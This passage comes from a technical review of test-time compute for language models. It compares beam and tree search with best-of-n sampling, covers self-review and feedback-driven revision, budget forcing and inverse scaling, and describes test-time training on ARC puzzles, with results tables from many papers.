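| Mistral-7B | 256 samples | 8.70 × 10¹⁴ | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | REBASE, 32 solutions | 1.36 × 10¹⁴ | 45.0% |
| Llemma-7B | 256 samples | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B | REBASE, 32 solutions | 1.48 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B | 64 samples | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B | REBASE, 32 solutions | 7.08 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% |

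The 7-billion-parameter models needed six to seven times less compute with REBASE than with plain sampling, and the gains came on the harder problems. The sevenfold figure compares REBASE with 256 samples, but the accuracy of sampling may have levelled off well before that. Compared with 64 samples from the larger model, REBASE used 1.7 times less compute. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than plain sampling at every budget, probably because of its rollouts.

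The operation counts also seem to leave out the verifier, which had 34 billion parameters. Dividing the counts by the number of samples gives about 280 tokens per solution for both Llemma models if the counts cover only the base model, but very different lengths for the two models if they include the verifier. The omission hardly affects the comparison between REBASE and sampling, because both use the verifier. But Wu and colleagues also concluded that the 7-billion-parameter model could match the 34-billion one with half the compute. With the verifier included, the smaller model would need roughly 1.5 times as much compute as the larger one.

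### Newer comparisons on mathematics

Cinquin and colleagues tested search on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and a process reward model of the same size.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 1.0 |
| Vote of 8 | 71.4% | 1.0 |
| Beam search keeping 1 of 6 candidates | 71.6% | 0.7 |
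| Beam search keeping 4 of 24 candidates | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |

No search method beat best-of-8, although most generated several times as many tokens, not counting the extra tokens the verifier processed. At least one of eight samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the base model often produced correct answers that the verifier failed to select. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the whole tree, was only 46.0% accurate and often failed to reach an answer.

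One test set sharply lowers the average for Monte Carlo tree search. On science and mathematics questions from the MMLU exam collection, it scored 31.7%, while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. On the two AIME competitions, the hardest sets, tree search solved 15 of 60 problems and best-of-8 solved 9. This is weak evidence that search helps on hard problems, because a fair test would have given best-of-n eleven times as many samples.

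Jeong and colleagues compared a small model using search with a large model answering once. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.6% alone and 76.2% with a beam search of 8 candidates per step, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 80.3%. For each token of the solution, the small model wrote 8 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter verifier read 8, which takes about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as one token from the large model. With search, the small model scored slightly higher than the large one on grade-school problems (94.7% against 93.9%) and slightly lower on olympiad problems (30.4% against 32.7%).

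### Provable scaling for beam search

Two papers from September 2026 report gains from beam searches that don't use a process reward model. The theoretical one is based on how small chances of error compound over a long solution. If the model takes the right step 80% of the time, it gets 20 steps in a row right about 1.2% of the time, so best-of-n needs around 90 samples on average to get one correct solution. With 40 steps, it needs around 7,500. A search that settles each step before moving on needs only enough samples at each step to find the right one.

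He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. They study a search that extends solutions one token at a time, estimates each token's probability by repeated sampling, and uses the reward model to score only finished responses. If the right token has probability 1/C at each position, ordinary beam search can need around C² samples per position, because rare tokens that happen to be sampled look more probable than they are and displace the right one. Their version, CF-Beam, discards rarely sampled tokens before ranking, which cuts the requirement to roughly C. The total number of samples then grows polynomially with the solution's length rather than exponentially.

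The proof assumes that the correct solution is more probable than any rival at every point, by a fixed margin per token. This is often false on hard problems, and He and colleagues show that without this assumption the search can lose the correct solution no matter how many samples it takes. The guarantee also covers only the search, so the possible loss from an inaccurate reward model at the end can still grow exponentially with length.

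Most of the experiments used a simulated language model. The only real model tested was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 500 problems that each required multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices.

| Method | Accuracy | Token samples |
|---|---|---|
| CF-Beam, keeping 2 partial solutions | 38.8% | 16,200 |
| Ordinary beam search, keeping 2 | 37.2% | 18,600 |
| Best-of-n | 33.2% | 16,800 |
| Majority voting | 30.4% | 16,800 |

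CF-Beam solved only eight more problems than ordinary beam search, too few to mean much, but both beat best-of-n by at least 4 points. Keeping 8 partial solutions, with larger budgets, raised CF-Beam to 55.0% and ordinary beam search to 53.6%. The sample count treats 12 draws from the same position as 12 units of compute. Someone running an open model computes that position once and gets every token's exact probability, so the search needs much less compute than the table suggests. Using exact probabilities also removes the sampling error that CF-Beam was designed to fix.

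### Beam search with counterfactual contexts

Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, get a score out of the base model itself. They compute how probable a partial solution is after a line saying that the response shows excellent reasoning, and again after a line saying that it shows wrong reasoning. Neither line appears in the output. The score of a partial solution is the average over its tokens of

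log p(token) + w · [log p(token | "excellent") − log p(token | "wrong")]

where w is the strength of the steering. The search writes 16 candidates at a time in blocks of tokens, keeps the best 4, and copies each one four times.

Tan and colleagues tested four models of 0.8 to 7 billion parameters on MATH-500, HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (science). With w = 0.25, the method beat ordinary beam search, which ranks by log p alone, on all 12 model-benchmark pairs, by 1.5 to 8.2 points (4.4 on average). With w = 0.7, it won on 10 of the 12, by up to 12.2 points. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the two lines. On MATH-500, the smallest model scored 50.9% with the excellent and wrong lines, 39.8% with no lines, and 38.0% with neutral lines about "control group one" and "control group two".

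The method took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary beam search. To check whether the extra time explained the gain, Tan and colleagues gave ordinary beam search 24 candidates instead of 16, which made it slower than their method on the two models they timed. On MATH-500, the w = 0.25 version still won by 1.0 to 8.9 points on three of the four models and lost by 0.4 on the fourth. They didn't compare it with majority voting or best-of-n, though, and drawing 16 independent samples is the obvious alternative use of the same tokens. The results therefore show an improvement over ordinary beam search, but not that beam search is the best use of the compute.

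### Why search often loses to sampling

The main problem is noisy step scores, especially early in a solution. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between the verifier's score for a step and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was lower still on types of problem that were not in the verifier's training data. Search therefore relies on the scores where they are least predictive. Monte Carlo tree search avoids some of this by scoring only finished answers, which is probably why it did well in the rankings, but its rollouts take a lot of compute.

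In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was a process reward model, and the other was perplexity, a measure of how probable the generated text is under the base model. A search of width k generated k² candidates per step.

| Base model | Width 1 | Width 4, scored by perplexity | Width 4, scored by reward model |
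|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 71.5% | 71.4% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 59.5% | 54.3% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | about 42.4% | 38.5% | 51.2% |

Dalal and colleagues explain the losses by the same over-optimisation that affects best-of-n. If right steps score Δ higher than wrong ones on average, and the noise in the scores has standard deviation σ, they put the largest useful number of candidates at

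1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

This is about 3 when Δ = σ, 8 when Δ = 2σ and 91 when Δ = 3σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. But the formula only gives the point where the best wrong candidate's expected score exceeds the right one's. As with best-of-n, random noise alone can't make search worse than a single sample. Perplexity probably did harm because it systematically favours some wrong steps, such as fluent but generic ones.

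The reward model's gains also took a lot of compute. At width 4, the search generates 16 times as many candidates as a single attempt, yet most of Mistral's gain came by width 2, where it reached 50.8%. The experiment had no best-of-16 for comparison.

Small pruning errors compound because beam search can't recover a path it has dropped. If a correct partial solution survives each round 95% of the time, it survives ten rounds about 60% of the time. In one biology problem, Dalal and colleagues found that the search dropped the path to the right answer because its perplexity score was 0.009 lower than that of a wrong one. In 44% of the 2,770 biology selections they examined, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart. Checking these margins on a small trial run doesn't require an answer key, and narrow margins suggest that a wider search won't help.

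Pruning also reduces variety. After a few rounds, all the remaining candidates may share the same first step, and if that step was wrong, they are all wrong. Jeong and colleagues found that many candidates in their searches were word for word the same for several steps. Final answers that share most of their reasoning add less to a vote than independent ones.

Deciding where a step ends is hard. Cinquin and colleagues ended a step at each blank line, while Tan and colleagues cut the text every fixed number of tokens. Accuracy in the latter's tests peaked at 32 tokens per block. Shorter blocks gave the scorer too little to judge, and longer ones left fewer chances to change course. Reasoning models make this harder because they often write something wrong and correct it a few paragraphs later, and a strict verifier could prune the solution before the correction. None of the 2025 and 2026 mathematics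 experiments above tested search on a model that writes such long chains of thought, so their results, good or bad, may not carry over to current reasoning models.

Beam search also leaves hardware idle. Unlike best-of-n, it requires every candidate to finish its step before the software can choose among them, so the short ones wait for the longest. Jeong and colleagues measured a median waiting time of 20% to 55% of the total, and it was longer on harder problems. In their tests, letting early finishers start their next step before the scores were in was faster for a few users at once. With more than 8 requests it was slower than waiting, because the model wrote many steps that the search later threw away. Their own system prunes such steps sooner, shares the work on identical text and groups the verifier calls. It handled up to 1.87 times as many requests as the best earlier system of this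 kind.

### Where search wins

Search works best when the score comes from a check the model can't easily game. Misaki and colleagues tested adaptive branching on CodeContests programming problems, using the public tests to guide the search and hidden tests to grade the final program. With GPT-4o and up to 128 calls per problem, it solved more problems than independent sampling or standard Monte Carlo tree search at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed about equally up to 64 calls, and adaptive branching did better as the budget rose to 512. Adaptive branching also beat independent sampling on most of three machine-learning competitions, though one of its two versions finished slightly behind on one.

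These comparisons matched the number of calls, not tokens. A call that refines a program must also read the earlier program and its test results, so adaptive branching used more compute per call than the charts show. Both models date from 2024. Still, the advantage makes sense, because a model can get more specific information about what to fix from a failed test than from a low reward-model score.

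Formal proof suits search for similar reasons. A Lean proof consists of separate commands, so the steps have clear boundaries. After each command, the proof checker either reports an error or lists what remains to be proved. The software can drop an invalid step immediately without losing a correct proof, and it can merge two branches that have reached the same remaining goals. The checker doesn't measure whether a valid step brings the proof closer to completion, so the search still needs an estimate of which branches are promising, which can be as noisy as any other step score.

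## Revising an answer, with and without outside feedback

A failed test or a rejected proof step gives a model information that it didn't have when it wrote its answer. Without such a check, a model revising its answer has only the question and its own draft. Researchers use "self-correction" for revision with or without such a check, and also for the revisions a reasoning model makes within its chain of thought. Papers that seem to contradict each other have therefore often tested different procedures.

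In self-review, the model finishes an answer, then gets a new prompt to look for mistakes and answer again. In revision with feedback, it also gets information about its draft from a test suite, a calculator, a search tool or a person, even if only that the answer is wrong. Lengthening the chain of thought needs no second request, because the software keeps the model reasoning for longer before it answers.

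### When a round of revision helps

Suppose a share p of the answers is right before a round of revision. Let a be the chance that the round turns a right answer wrong, and b the chance that it turns a wrong answer right. Accuracy after the round is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

so the round helps only if (1 − p)b is greater than pa. If a and b stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards

b / (a + b)

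wherever it starts.

| Start | a | b | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 58.0% | 56.4% | 53.3% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 65.0% | 68.8% | 75.3% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 87.5% | 85.6% | 82.4% | 80% |

The last two rows have the same rates, but revision raises accuracy for the model that starts at 60% and lowers it for the one that starts at 90%. At 90%, the model has nine right answers for every wrong one, so revision helps only if b is more than nine times a. At 95%, b must be more than 19 times a. A revision prompt that helped an older base model can therefore lower the accuracy of a better one, unless the better model also reviews its work much more reliably.

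The limit is usually too optimistic about later rounds. The first round repairs the easiest mistakes, so b tends to fall afterwards.

### The 2023 evidence against self-review

Several papers from 2023 reported large gains from self-review. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains came from using the answer key. The experiments behind those gains compared each answer with the official one and stopped revising as soon as the two matched. This sets a to zero, so accuracy can't fall.

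With this rule, two rounds of review raised GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 84.3% on grade-school word problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Random guessing would produce most of the CommonSenseQA gain. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, a random guess among the other four is right a quarter of the time. If that guess is also wrong, another among the remaining three is right a third of the time. Together, the two guesses would correct half the errors and raise the score to 87.9%.

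Huang and colleagues then took the answer key away and let the model decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, word problems | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, word problems | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

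Each review took two extra calls, one to criticise the answer and one to write a new one. Apart from GPT-3.5, the models answered only 200 questions per benchmark, so the smaller drops in accuracy could be due to chance. But review didn't improve accuracy in any of these tests, and rewording the review prompt didn't help. On word problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it changed one, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

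Huang and colleagues also found a case where review helped because the first prompt was weak. The task was to write text that included required words, and the review prompt described it more fully than the first prompt did. Review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without review and 75.1 with it.

### Training a model to correct itself

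Those models had not been trained to review their own answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to do so. Before that training, prompting the model to review its answers cut its accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.6% to 41.4%.

They first tried fine-tuning the model on examples of successful repairs, which gained at most 1.8 points. Some versions still changed right answers. When the training data also included examples of right answers left unchanged, one version stopped making corrections and scored 55.0% both before and after review. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same problem, because a model can earn the full reward by writing a good first answer and then repeating it.

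Their method, SCoRe, prevents this in two stages.

1. Reinforcement learning rewards only the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model keeps making its usual mistakes on the first try, so it has something to repair.
2. Training then rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α × (second reward − first reward), where a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A repair earns an extra α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and copying the first answer earns no bonus.

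After training, the model scored 60.0% on its first answers and 64.4% on its second. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because revision lowered the original model's score by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4. Most of that improvement came from revision no longer lowering the score. The trained model's second answers scored 11.8 points higher than the original model's first answers, with 7.4 points coming from better first answers and 4.4 from revision. For programming, Kumar and colleagues trained a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. It gained more from revision, scoring 52.4% on its first answers to the HumanEval problems and 64.6% on its second.

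*REIN* (2026) also trains a model to reflect on its draft, and to abstain when the draft is unreliable. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong. The table converts both papers' results into a and b. Kumar and colleagues report changed answers as shares of all problems, so the share corrected has to be divided by the share that was wrong at first, and the share made wrong by the share that was right at first.

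| System | First answer | a | b | Second answer | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with a review prompt | 52.6% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 41.4% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 6.9% | 11.3% | 54.2% | 62% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 2.3% | 14.5% | 64.4% | 86% |
| *REIN* | 76.7% | 0.9% | 11.0% | 78.5% | 92% |

Training lowered a far more than it raised b, so the models mostly learned to leave right answers alone, and at least 85% of their wrong answers stayed wrong. The limits depend on every later round working as well as the first. Kumar and colleagues did not test this because they trained only one round of revision.

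### Checking, correcting and then voting

In SETS, by Chen and colleagues, a model checks and corrects several answers before a vote. The method needs no training. For each answer, the model lists the problem's conditions, checks the answer against them and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "incorrect", the model writes a new answer after seeing all its earlier answers and verdicts. It repeats this until it approves an answer or reaches a maximum number of rounds. The final vote can still come out right if revision occasionally spoils a correct answer.

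Chen and colleagues also tested checking and correcting without the vote. The third column below gives the share of answers flagged as wrong that really were wrong.

| Model and task | First answer | Flags that were correct | Change after 1 round | After 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, predicting a program's output | 53.2% | 89% | +18.8 | +22.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, trip planning | 43.4% | 98% | +6.9 | +10.9 |
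| Gemini 2.5 Flash, meeting planning | 74.3% | 74% | +10.2 | +12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME | 10.0% | 95% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH-500 | 94.8% | 15% | −3.8 | −1.8 |

Planning suits this method because a schedule is easier to check than to write, since the model can go through the conditions one at a time. Checking the answer to a competition problem often means solving it again. On MATH-500, about six of every seven answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged as wrong were actually right, so most revisions had nothing to repair. The answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged on AIME were nearly always wrong, but the model still couldn't find the right ones.

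SETS helps a reasoning model on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with its thinking mode on, 100,000 output tokens per problem. SETS scored 71.6% on meeting planning, compared with 62.7% for plain voting. On AIME the scores were 66.7% and 65.0%, a difference of one problem in 60. Each score again comes from the settings that worked best for that method on the test problems, so the smaller differences mean little.

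### Whether reasoning models correct themselves unaided

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" in their chains of thought. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models, used another model to find each place a candidate answer appeared, and compared each candidate with the next.

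More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Training on solutions with more reflection raised accuracy, but almost entirely by improving the first answer. Adding more examples of successful corrections didn't help either, as two small models corrected a wrong candidate in the next step only about 4% to 6% of the time, whatever the mix of examples.

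Reflection can still improve accuracy. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The full chain used 43% more tokens and made a fifth fewer errors. In Althoubi's MATH-500 tests, voting over eight samples used eight times the tokens and removed about a quarter of the errors. The definition of reflection also leaves out mistakes the model detects before it reaches a complete answer.

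Reasoning models do catch some of those earlier mistakes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning. Qwen3-4B openly corrected 42.7% of the errors on word problems and 81.9% on MATH-500. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family did so less than 6% of the time on word problems, yet in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer with the error still in the text. These are easy benchmarks, and a model may notice inserted errors more easily than its own. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B recognised 44.1% of another model's flawed puzzle solutions but only 17.3% of its own.

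Models have become better at reviewing their own finished answers since 2023, but doing so still adds little. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and scored each answer against a checklist of about ten items. The models could revise their answers up to four times without help. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and finished at 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers on AIME 2024 but gained only 0.8 points on the checklist problems.

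Results from 2026 are similar. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models that critiqued and revised their answers solved only two more of the 60 hard mathematics problems than they did with a single attempt. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, the models sometimes submitted a right answer and then replaced it. Reasoning models therefore correct themselves to a modest extent, mainly before they give a first answer.

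### What outside feedback adds

The same models did far better when Lee and colleagues showed them which checklist items their answers had missed. Most proprietary models and most open models with at least 70 billion parameters scored above 90% by the fifth answer. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of 79.7 points. This feedback was unusually informative, though, because each missing item described part of what the grader was checking for, and a user who could write that list would already know much of the answer.

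*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that search for sources and write long reports. One round of outside feedback on the research process raised scores by 8 to 15 points, while self-reflection added almost nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met a net 135 more grading criteria after feedback and 1 more after self-reflection. Revisions broke a similar number of criteria in both cases, so feedback raised b, the rate of fixing errors, and left a, the rate of breaking what was already right, about the same. A second round of feedback raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 1.3 points and lowered GPT-4.1's by 5.0.

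Feedback helps more when it locates the mistake more precisely. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) argues that finding a solution's first wrong step narrows the search far more than rejecting the whole solution, which narrows it very little. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two choices at each, and only one of the 1,048,576 paths is right. Learning that an attempt failed rules out only that path. If the feedback also places the first mistake at step 5, then the first four choices were right and the fifth should be switched, which leaves 32,768 paths.

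A model that criticises its own work may miss its errors. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, and that no internal critique can supply knowledge the model lacks. Compiler errors and failed tests come from outside the model, so they can reveal mistakes it would miss.

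### Forcing a longer chain of thought

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced "budget forcing", a very simple way to control how long a model thinks. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. To shorten the fine-tuned model's reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage, so the model must answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen it, the software replaces that marker with "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop thinking.

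Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. It levelled off after six forced continuations, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word made little difference. After two continuations, the model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word, and none of these improved on the 93.0% it scored on MATH-500 without forcing.

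Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the rise in such curves comes from caps that cut chains off early. Problems that need long solutions fail first, and raising the cap lets the model solve them again. Wu got the same kind of curve from models with no training in long reasoning. A curve made this way can climb steeply without ever exceeding the accuracy the model reaches with no cap.

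Lengthening had much weaker effects. Wu added "Wait" twice to the answers of four other models on AIME 2024, with these average results.

| Model | First answer | After two "Waits" | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

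Of the four models, only the one with long-reasoning training from DeepSeek-R1 scored well, and it gained nothing. The others gained the equivalent of one problem or less out of 30.

### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning makes the answer worse. In one, the model has to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or Python code. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always correct with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was mathematical, and to about 80% when it was code. The longer chains contained repeated attempts to use the irrelevant details.

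In another task, the model predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours studied was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which predict grades less well. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely fixed this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled tests, they asked the model for a given amount of thinking. In the natural tests, they drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. The natural tests are weaker evidence, because a model that goes wrong early may produce a longer chain as a result. Muennighoff and colleagues found that when they resampled s1's answers until every chain was under a limit, the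 shorter chains were more accurate, probably because the model had been on the right track from the start.

DeepSeek-R1's sharpest drop, from 70% to 30% with five distracting sentences, appeared only in the natural tests. Claude Opus 4's drops on the counting tasks appeared in both the natural and controlled tests, so the extra thinking itself probably did harm there. On logic-grid puzzles, longer answers did worse for all three main models in the natural tests, but the controlled results were mixed, and OpenAI's o3 improved on the largest grids.

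The effect depends heavily on the task. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on four standard arithmetic benchmarks, one of which contains irrelevant sentences. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle distractions better. It's worth testing both low and high effort settings for an application that puts a lot of irrelevant text in the prompt, such as one that retrieves documents automatically.

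### Signs that revision is failing

The first sign is an answer that flips back and forth. Wu found that s1 solved one AIME problem after one "Wait", but after two it got that problem wrong and solved a different one. Average accuracy can hide this. If 60% of answers are right, and each round spoils 20% of the right answers and repairs 30% of the wrong ones, then each round spoils 12% of all answers and repairs 12%. Accuracy stays at 60% from the first draft to the last, while nearly a quarter of the answers change between right and wrong each round. Comparing successive drafts problem by problem reveals the flipping even without an answer key.

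Models can also fail in the opposite way, wasting tokens on new drafts that barely differ from the last. After a second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time, often after a phrase such as "Let's re-check this". Wu tried a much higher sampling temperature, which cut the exact repeats to 3.3%, but the answers still stayed the same 80% of the time, and the accuracy of the first response fell from 28.3% to 20.0%. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the text changed between drafts and found that their fine-tuned models often left the first draft unchanged.

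The most damaging failure is a model abandoning correct answers when prompted to reconsider. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model was shown its own answer and told it was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed about 6% of its wrong ones. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this message lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points early in training and by about 9 points after a later stage of preference training.

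A verifier that flags right answers as wrong would do similar damage. If it flags 10% of them and the model abandons 30% of those, a is 3%. For a base model that is right 95% of the time, b would then have to exceed 57% for the round to help. A developer can measure the abandonment rate in advance by taking answers known to be right, telling the model they are wrong, and counting how many it changes.

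## Training the model on the test problem

Test-time training works best when the problem comes with solved examples, so much of the research uses ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, where a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is a harder set in the same format.

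### The procedure and its variants

1. The software builds training examples from the problem. For an ARC puzzle, it can hide the output of one pair and train the model to produce it from the others. It also makes transformed copies by rotating or reflecting the grids, or by swapping colours. Every pair in a copy gets the same change, so the copy still has a consistent rule.
2. It trains the model on these examples, updating all the weights or a small part of them.
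3. The updated model answers the original question, often several times.
4. The software discards the update, or keeps it for the next problem.

Language-model systems usually leave the original weights alone in step 2 and train a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices A and B whose product the software adds to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + s · BA

where s is a fixed scale. If W has 2,560 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 256, training adjusts 1.3 million numbers instead of 6.6 million. Niu and colleagues list even smaller targets, such as the model's normalisation layers or a learned prompt.

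| Variant | Where the training signal comes from | What happens to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on demonstrations | The problem's own solved examples | Usually discarded after each puzzle |
| Reinforcement learning on unlabelled problems | Agreement with the model's most common answer | Usually kept for later problems |
| Small network trained from scratch | Solved examples from one puzzle or many | Discarded, or shared by all the puzzles |
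| Continued training on one open problem | A program that scores each attempt | Not needed once a good solution exists |

### The cost in GPU-seconds

Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. But the text of a training example is known in advance, so the GPU can process all its tokens together instead of loading the weights again for each one. Training therefore takes less than three times as much GPU time per token as generation.

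Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, give timings for both kinds of work on the ARC contest's computer. It has four L4 GPUs, and the contest allows 12 hours for 240 hidden puzzles, an average of 720 GPU-seconds each. NVARC, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes the answer grid directly, took 193 to 870 GPU-seconds to train on a puzzle and 517 to 1,371 for the whole puzzle. Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model that they did not train during the run, wrote about 490 tokens per second on the four GPUs, or 122 per GPU-second.

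Training NVARC on one puzzle takes as much GPU time as writing 24,000 to 107,000 tokens with Qwen3.8-27B. The average allowance of 720 GPU-seconds is enough to write about 88,000 tokens.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much GPU time the parallel processing saves. A typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes about 3,000 tokens in NVARC's format, so 128 transformed copies come to about 390,000 tokens. Three passes per token through the 4-billion-parameter model require as much arithmetic as generating 174,000 tokens with the 27-billion-parameter model, which would take about 1,400 GPU-seconds. The training took between a seventh and two-thirds of that time.

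With the full 12 hours, the fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B scored 44.0% on hidden puzzles, while the best NVARC configuration averaged 33.1%. Qwen is much larger and also wrote programs to check its answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of test-time training. It does show that, with a fixed number of GPU-seconds, it may be better to use them on a stronger base model's reasoning.

### How contest entries train on a puzzle

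In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT trained a separate adapter for each ARC puzzle on the puzzle's demonstrations, with one held out, and on transformed copies of them. ARC Prize (2024), which runs the contest, reported that the MIT group and researchers at Cornell together scored 47.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The Cornell group had found that models writing a program solve different kinds of puzzles from models writing the grid directly, so some of that score probably came from combining the two kinds of model.

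The ARChitects, who had the top score in the 2024 contest, fine-tuned a language model to write grids as text and then trained it further on each test puzzle. NVARC, the 2025 winner, follows their design. Nguyen and Trinh describe its five steps.

1. Train a fresh rank-256 adapter, in one pass, on 128 copies of the demonstrations (8 rotations and reflections × 16 colour swaps).
2. Write each test input in 16 transformed versions.
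3. For each version, search over possible answer grids and drop any partial grid whose probability falls to 0.2 or below.
4. Undo the transformations and have the model rate each distinct candidate in 8 new versions, according to how probable it finds the grid.
5. Score each candidate by the number of times the search found it, minus its average negative log-probability from step 4. Submit the best two.

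The cut-off in step 3 keeps the search small. The probabilities of different answers add up to at most 1, so no version can yield more than four answers above 0.2. The search works only if training has made the model confident in one or two grids, because it would return nothing if the model spread its probability evenly over twenty.

Other entries kept test-time training but changed the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ARChitects switched in 2025 to a masked-diffusion model, which fills in hidden cells and then refines its own output. MindsAI, in third place, combined test-time training with voting over transformed copies of each puzzle. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using per-puzzle adapters on a modified LongT5, an older type of language model.

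In 2026, Nguyen and Trinh kept NVARC's five steps and improved what came before those steps. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles raised the average score from 29.0% to 31.7%, and better scheduling across the four GPUs raised it to 33.1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 contest winner scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, but gives no breakdown of how much training at test time contributed.

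### What the updates add

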